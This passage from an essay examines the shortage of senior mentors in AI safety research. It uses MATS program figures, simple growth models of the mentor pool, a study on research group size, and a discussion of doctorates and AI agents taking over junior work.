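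A mentee could borrow this method. Asking "Why don't you like it?" may prompt the mentor to invent a reason, so it might be better to ask which earlier projects the idea resembles, what happened to them and when the mentor first noticed something wrong. The mentor may remember these cases selectively, but the mentee can look some of them up. The nurses' clues were much easier to test than a mentor's, however, because the babies either became ill or did not.

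A reason that a mentor thinks of after rejecting a project can still be a good argument against it, even if it doesn't explain the rejection. For example, the mentor may have disliked the probe because a similar project once went badly, and only afterwards noticed that the true and false statements in the probe's training data were about different subjects. The mentee can check this in the dataset.

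People should therefore ask mentors for more explanation on some decisions than on others. A mentee with ten weeks and a trusted mentor can reasonably drop an idea on the mentor's hunch, because the mentee has other ideas to try. A program that decides what dozens of people will work on should require more than a hunch, since one unexplained preference can affect all of them.

### What mentors could record

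Tetlock could show that his experts were no better than newspaper readers because he had written their forecasts down. Mentors could also record their forecasts. Before a project starts, or before another group publishes its results, a mentor could write down whether they expect the method to work and whether they expect anyone outside the group to use it within two years. MATS's research taste test cannot provide this kind of evidence because its scenario was fictional, so there are no results to compare the answers with.

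A mentor who gets 35 of 50 predictions right is probably not guessing, since someone tossing a coin would do that well only about once in 300 tries. Comparing two mentors takes many more predictions, about 350 from each to tell one who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. Records like these could identify mentors whose advice is no better than chance, but they couldn't produce a reliable ranking.

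They would also cover only questions whose answers become known fairly soon, and an excellent record on those could make a mentor overconfident about which problems matter.

A program could check mentors' judgment without waiting for research results by showing them ten proposals, then showing them the same ten several months later, reworded and mixed with new ones. If a mentor reverses three verdicts, at least three of the 20 verdicts on those proposals must be wrong, so the mentor was right at most 85% of the time. Perfect consistency would prove much less about the mentor's judgment, because a mentor could apply the same prejudice both times.

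Klein's premortem is another quick method. Before a project begins, everyone involved imagines that it has failed badly and spends two minutes writing down why. People find more faults in a plan when they treat its failure as certain, and the exercise makes it easier to raise doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. In Klein's version the leader reads out a reason first, but with a mentor and a mentee it would probably be better for the mentee to go first, before they know what the mentor thinks.

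## What follows when few senior researchers can mentor

If newcomers learn research taste mainly through close supervision, the field can gain people with good judgment only as fast as its existing researchers can supervise them. Employers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 said supervisors are scarce because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, also found a good supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them.

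Yet MATS turns mentors away. For winter 2024–25, it planned to admit 80 mentees, but 87 people applied to mentor and together asked for about 223. One commenter, who had assumed that most senior researchers were too busy, called this "wild". Someone replied that 115 people had applied to mentor in summer 2025.

### Why mentors seem both scarce and plentiful

Mentoring someone at MATS takes far less time than training an employee. At the median of two hours a week per mentee, mentoring 223 people through a ten-week program would take about 4,500 hours. The same time would cover only 45 new employees' supervision for a year. A senior researcher may therefore have time for one or two mentees but not for a new employee.

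The 223 was also only the number of places applicants expected to fill. Some mentors then accepted fewer mentees than MATS offered them. MATS gave the spare places to other mentors, including some from its waiting list, but still had only 77 mentees.

Even so, MATS has added mentors much faster than mentees since its first full-scale program, as MATS's *Summer 2022*, MATS's *Summer 2025* and MATS's *Summer 2026* show:

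| Program | Applied to mentor | Mentors | Mentees | Mentees per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Not reported | 7 | 31 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | Not reported | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

Between summer 2022 and summer 2026, the number of mentors rose by an average of 94% a year and the number of mentees by 40%. Some mentees have several mentors, so the last column understates how many people a typical mentor works with. Still, MATS probably has enough willing mentors to grow, and money may limit its size instead. For summer 2027, MATS is offering each mentee a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for compute, as well as housing, food and travel. For 120 mentees, the stipends and compute alone would come to $5.2 million.

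Adding up the mentors from every program would overstate the supply, because some people mentor for several. For example, one of MATS's current mentors has also mentored for three other programs. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the public lists of projects and mentors from four fellowships, and someone could use those lists to count each mentor once.

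Jobs with supervision are much harder to find than mentors. Ryan Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that fast-growing organisations mainly ask whether a new hire is good enough to justify the extra management. He described managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people under them, and one on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18. Meeting 18 people for an hour each would take nearly half of a 40-hour week.

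Kidd also estimated that the field was growing by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70%. If applications grow by 50% a year, the number of applicants for each person already in the field rises by 20% a year and doubles in less than four years. A shortage of supervisors doesn't limit hiring everywhere. Some larger organisations told MATS they had people to supervise new staff but couldn't get approval for the positions.

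The apprenticeship claim depends on how many mentors have judgment worth learning, and nobody knows that number. Suppose ten of the 100 MATS mentors in summer 2026 were much better than the rest at choosing problems. With three mentees each, they could teach 30 people, a quarter of that summer's program. MATS now consults between 20 and 40 researchers and leaders of organisations about which mentors to accept, but they have no record of which problems turned out to matter. Good mentors could be in severely short supply even while MATS rejects half of the people who apply to mentor.

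### How fast the number of mentors could grow

A simple model shows how quickly mentors could train their own successors. Suppose each mentor takes three new mentees a year, a tenth of the mentees become mentors, and 5% of mentors leave each year. Each mentor then produces 0.3 new mentors a year. If there are M(t) mentors in year t, the number a year later is

M(t + 1) = 0.95M(t) + 0.3M(t) = 1.25M(t).

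The pool grows by 25% a year and doubles in about 3.1 years.

This is too optimistic, because few people are ready to mentor as soon as they finish their own training. If new mentors appear three years later, the equation becomes

M(t + 1) = 0.95M(t) + 0.3M(t − 3).

If the number of mentors is multiplied by x each year in the long run, then x⁴ = 0.95x³ + 0.3, which gives x ≈ 1.15. The pool now grows by about 15% a year and doubles in five years.

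| Mentees who become mentors | Extra delay | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 3 years | 15% | 5.0 years |
| 10% | 5 years | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 25% | 3.1 years |

Doubling the share of mentees who become mentors makes up for a three-year delay. Taking six mentees a year instead of three would help just as much, but only if mentees in the larger groups were still as likely to become mentors.

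All these numbers are invented, and the model leaves out people who learned to do research elsewhere. MATS could not have increased its number of mentors by 94% a year by relying on former mentees, so most of the growth must have come from researchers who were already experienced. Growth from this source can't continue at the same rate, because eventually most senior researchers who want to mentor will have applied.

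Training new mentors is also slow compared with AI progress. In the podcast, Kidd cited a forecast that AI would pass a demanding two-hour version of the Turing test around 2033, with a 20% chance that it would do so by 2028. If the pool of mentors grows by 15% a year from the end of 2026, it will be about two and a half times as large by the middle of 2033, but only a third larger by the end of 2028. A newcomer who needs three years to become a mentor would not be ready until about 2030, so if AI passes the test by 2028, the field would have to rely on the mentors it already has.

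### What a new mentor costs

Every hour of mentoring is an hour a senior researcher could have spent on research. At two hours a week each, three mentees take up 15% of a 40-hour week, or about seven working weeks a year. If one in ten mentees becomes a mentor, producing one new mentor takes about 24 weeks of a senior researcher's time, roughly enough for a six-month project. If only one in 50 does, it takes 120 weeks.

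The 24 weeks seem well worth it if the new mentor goes on to do ten years of good research, but they are harder to justify if a few people have unusually good judgment and the next two years matter most.

Mentors also get research done in return. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, tells applicants that he highly values fast execution, because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. This division of labor is sensible and probably makes mentoring less work for him. But a mentee who executes quickly while the mentor steers may get little practice in choosing problems, and may be no closer to becoming a mentor.

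### Larger groups

When mentors are scarce, the simplest response is for each one to take more people. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) used records of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics to study how mentees fared after training in groups of different sizes. They measured group size by counting everyone the mentor trained within five years of the mentee's graduation, then compared mentees from the largest quarter of groups with those from the smallest quarter.

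The study is especially useful here because it measures survival in academia as the share of mentees who trained at least one mentee of their own within 25 years.

Mentees from large groups were much less likely to stay in academia. For physics in 1990, Physics World's *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave* reports that 61% of those from small groups stayed, compared with 33% from large ones. At those rates, a mentor who trains three people in a small group produces about 1.8 new mentors, while one who trains ten in a large group produces 3.3. A large group produces more new mentors if it is more than about 1.85 times the size of a small one, but about two of its members leave academia for each one who stays, roughly three times the ratio in small groups.

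Among mentees who stayed, those from large groups received more citations and trained more people themselves. They may have learned more in large groups, or large groups may simply have lost more of their weaker members. If two groups start with equally good mentees and teach them equally well, but one keeps the best third and the other keeps the best 60%, those who remain in the first group will do better on average. When Xing and colleagues included everyone who had started, mentees from small groups had more citations on average and, in every field except chemistry, trained more people.

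Xing and colleagues think the mentor's attention explains much of the difference in survival. In large groups, people who survived had usually written more papers with their mentor during training than people who dropped out, but there was no noticeable difference in small groups. Mentees were also less likely to survive if their mentor published a lot each year, perhaps because the mentor was busier. But mentors may have chosen to write papers with the mentees who seemed most promising, in which case the extra attention would partly reflect the mentees' ability.

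The difference remained among mentees with similar early careers and similar mentors. However, the records come from a website where volunteers report who trained whom, so some people who seem to have trained nobody may just have incomplete entries. Many chemists also leave universities for good jobs in industry, and an alignment researcher who joins an AI company hasn't left the field.

Xing, Ma and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the published version of the study, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (2025), and found the pattern at universities of different prestige. By then they had data on more than 1.5 million researchers, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025). Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports that survival was 38% to 48% lower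 in large groups between the 1980s and 1995.

Groups at MATS are still small. In winter 2024–25, the typical mentee shared a mentor with two others, up from one other the summer before. Adding a fourth mentee may only slightly reduce the attention the others get, but a mentor with 15 would have to decide who gets attention.

### Sharing the work of supervision

A senior researcher can reach more people by having recent mentees supervise newer ones. Suppose a mentor spends two hours a week with each of three experienced mentees, and each of them supervises three newcomers. The mentor then supports 12 people in six hours a week, whereas supervising all 12 directly would take 24 hours.

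Many university laboratories already work this way. Gleave notes that new doctoral students often start under a senior student or a postdoctoral researcher and become more independent later. In autumn 2026, one of MATS's biosecurity mentors planned to meet mentees for 30 to 60 minutes a week, with a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student from the same group also giving them feedback about once a week. NERDS, the Copenhagen research group where some of the work on group size took place, says it is fairly big but has several mentors who are not too busy.

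Tiers also let people practise mentoring during the years they would otherwise spend waiting to become mentors. In the growth model, removing the three-year wait raises growth from 15% to 25% a year. But someone with a year's experience may have little judgment to pass on, and new mistakes can be added each time it is passed on. Gleave worries about this at non-profit alignment organisations, whose staff are often too junior to mentor well.

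Recent mentees are probably better at teaching newcomers how to run experiments than how to choose projects. Someone who spent last year training lie-detecting probes can warn a newcomer that the true and false statements in a dataset are about different subjects, so a probe might learn to detect the subject instead. But they may not know whether another probe is worth building. Senior mentors could leave advice on experiments to recent mentees and use their few available hours to help newcomers choose projects.

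Research managers like those at MATS can take over part of a mentor's work, including grant applications and deadlines. If a mentor spends two hours a week on supervision and a manager can do half of that work, the mentor can supervise twice as many people in the same time.

This would help little if managers were as scarce as mentors. Kidd says it is very hard to find people who manage others well and also have enough research experience, and that organisations with 10 to 30 staff want them more than any other kind of hire. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the senior people the field lacks. But someone who is good at planning and at noticing when people are stuck doesn't need outstanding research taste, so the field might be able to recruit managers from laboratories and companies that don't work on alignment.

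A manager's summary can also hide what a mentor most needs to see. If the manager reports that a probe detects lies with 99% accuracy, the mentor may move on to the next project. If the mentor sees the test questions, they may notice that the probe could answer them by recognising topics instead of detecting lies. Managers save mentors the most time by handling schedules and paperwork, but could do harm by deciding which results a mentor sees.

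### Longer placements

A mentee who meets with a mentor for an hour a week gets 12 hours over 12 weeks, and about 64 hours in total if the meetings continue through a 12-month extension. A doctoral student would get 130 hours over five years, even at Gleave's minimum of an hour every other week.

More time with a mentor should help, particularly if mentees need to master other skills before they choose problems. But the 130 hours a mentor spends on one doctoral student could go to about 11 people in a 12-week program. If one in ten of those people became a mentor, the short program would produce more new mentors per hour of mentoring, even if every doctoral student became one. This comparison overstates the advantage of short programs, because most of their mentees need years of further training from somebody else before they can mentor.

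In August 2026, MATS launched a Residency that lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. One track is a two-year research post for people who might otherwise do a doctorate or a postdoc. The Residency is for researchers who already have a substantial body of work, so it does little for beginners.

Another track, a residency for experienced researchers from nearby fields, may do more to increase the number of mentors. Machine learning professors who want to move into AI safety, for example, already know how to do research and may have supervised students for years. If ten residents a year became mentors, they would add 10% to a pool of 100, without the field having to train anyone from scratch. They would still need to learn which problems matter for safety, and good teachers are probably hardest to find for that part of research taste.

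### Doctoral study

A doctorate lets newcomers learn from people outside the small group of senior alignment researchers. Gleave argues that professors in top departments have at least ten years of research experience and are comparable to senior team leads at the best industry labs. They also have an incentive to teach well, because others judge them partly by how their students do. Students can learn to predict the judgments of several professors and senior students as well as their supervisor's.

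Following Gleave's advice would also take little of senior alignment researchers' time. He suggests that students write up their best ideas in one or two pages, then ask researchers outside safety whether an idea is feasible and safety researchers whether it would reduce risk. A professor who knows nothing about alignment could explain why the probe will learn topics. The student would need an alignment researcher only to judge whether a working probe would make anyone safer.

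Critics of Gleave's post question how much students would learn. One argues that many doctorates teach bad methods and writing that obscures more than it explains, and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave agrees that students should avoid such supervisors, but says that even a mediocre one teaches habits such as comparing a method with a simple baseline and repeating an experiment with different random seeds. He often finds these habits missing in people in AI safety who have had neither a doctorate nor a close mentor. He also acknowledges that universities may be selecting people who would have become good researchers anyway.

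Another critic, who has a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimates that students spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programs. Over five years of full-time work, 1% would be roughly 100 hours. To match that, a mentee working full-time for 12 weeks would have to spend about a fifth of the program on problem choice.

The length of a doctorate matters more if AI is advancing quickly. Gleave says a doctorate looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world, within five years. If it is ten years away, a new graduate would still have five years to lead research. A commenter objects that people who say "within ten years" often mean that transformative AI could arrive at any time, including next year. Another replies that five years of study could still be worthwhile if it made someone's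 research three times as valuable.

Either commenter could be right, depending on how soon transformative AI is likely to arrive and how much a doctorate improves someone's research. Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, has an even chance of arriving within h years, and ends the usefulness of research when it arrives. Someone who spends five years on a doctorate before starting useful research keeps 2^(−5/h) of the research time they could otherwise expect. If h is ten years, they keep 71%, so the doctorate is worthwhile if it makes their research at least 1.4 times as valuable. If h is two years, they keep only 18%, and their research would have to become 5.7 times as valuable. A doctorate that triples the value of their research is worthwhile if h is longer than about 3.2 years.

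This assumes that nothing a student does during the doctorate is useful, which is too pessimistic about students who work on alignment from the start. Students can also leave if something better comes up, as *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out, although leaving may upset their supervisor. But a doctorate does little good if it makes someone miserable, and one commenter on Gleave's post lists depression and low pay among the most common objections to doing one. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctoral program in AI safety, collects reasons not to start a doctorate.

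Universities may also be running out of suitable supervisors. One commenter says many academics willing to supervise AI safety work are leaving for industry. Another expects AI companies to train many more alignment researchers than universities will. OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates. One OpenAI researcher with no undergraduate degree describes getting direct mentorship from a manager and advice from many colleagues. A newcomer who can get a job like that may not need a doctorate, but few companies have the time to train beginners.

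### Choosing future mentors

Mentors could also give more of their time to people who are likely to become mentors themselves. In the growth model, raising the share of mentees who become mentors from 10% to 20% has the same effect as doubling the size of every group, and takes no more of the mentors' time.

It is hard to predict who will become a good mentor. Applications to MATS only roughly predict how mentors later rate participants, and those ratings measure how well someone did research in the program, not how well they would teach. Someone who does excellent research alone may also have no interest in supervising others.

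Suppose information about mentees explains 25% of the variation in who will make a good mentor, about as much of the variation in ratings as applications explained in one MATS program. If 10% of all candidates would become mentors and the field helped only the more promising half, about 17% of that half would become mentors. With a three-year delay, the pool of mentors would grow by about 22% a year instead of 15%. MATS already rejects most applicants, so selecting on the same information again would help less.

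Watching people work would provide new information. Some employers suggested four-week trials to MATS, which would let the employers assess four or five times as many people as they can now. The trials would produce less research, and four weeks may be too short to show how well someone chooses problems, since some employers find even three months too short to tell who can work independently. A mentor could learn more about how well a mentee teaches by having the mentee supervise a newcomer for a few weeks during an extension, then asking the newcomer to explain why the group dropped certain ideas.

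Concentrating on likely mentors disadvantages everyone else. Many people do useful research without ever supervising anyone, and those who develop slowly would get less help when they most need it.

### When AI does the junior work

The people MATS interviewed expect AI to make research taste more valuable and junior jobs scarcer. Some teams at leading AI companies said the way they work had "completely changed" in three years. AI agents now write whole software features, and senior engineers get much more out of the agents because they notice when the code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept whatever the agent produces, which someone later has to rewrite.

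These organisations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people with research taste who can direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations also thought that people who create new research agendas would become more valuable within two years. When a commenter asked whether the forecasts in a similar 2024 MATS report had come true, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but that the broad direction seemed right.

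If these forecasts are correct, newcomers may lose the work they used to learn taste from. Apprentice tailors in Liberia could learn by sewing on buttons because the shop needed buttons sewn on. A mentor whose agent checks a paper's results in an hour has less reason to give that job to a newcomer who needs a week.

Mentors would also have less to gain from taking a mentee. Someone who accepts mentees mainly for their speed in running experiments could direct agents instead. Checking the agents' work takes the same judgment and the same hours as supervising people, so a mentor would give up more research for each hour spent with a newcomer.

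AI could also help newcomers learn faster. If agents cut a six-month project to one month, a researcher could finish 60 projects in five years instead of ten. They would get six times as much feedback on whether their ideas worked, though they might still not know which ones mattered for safety. A newcomer who directs agents also has to decide from the first day what the agents should work on, a decision a junior researcher might once have waited years to make. Kidd thinks young people have a good chance of standing out because they have used the latest tools constantly. Newcomers would still need someone to tell them when the agents' work is bad, at least until AI models can do that reliably.

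Junior researchers who do useful work offset part of the cost of supervising them. Once AI agents can do that work more cheaply, an organisation that trains newcomers bears the whole cost and may then lose them to another employer. Each organisation would prefer to hire people trained elsewhere, so most of the money would probably have to come from philanthropists or governments.
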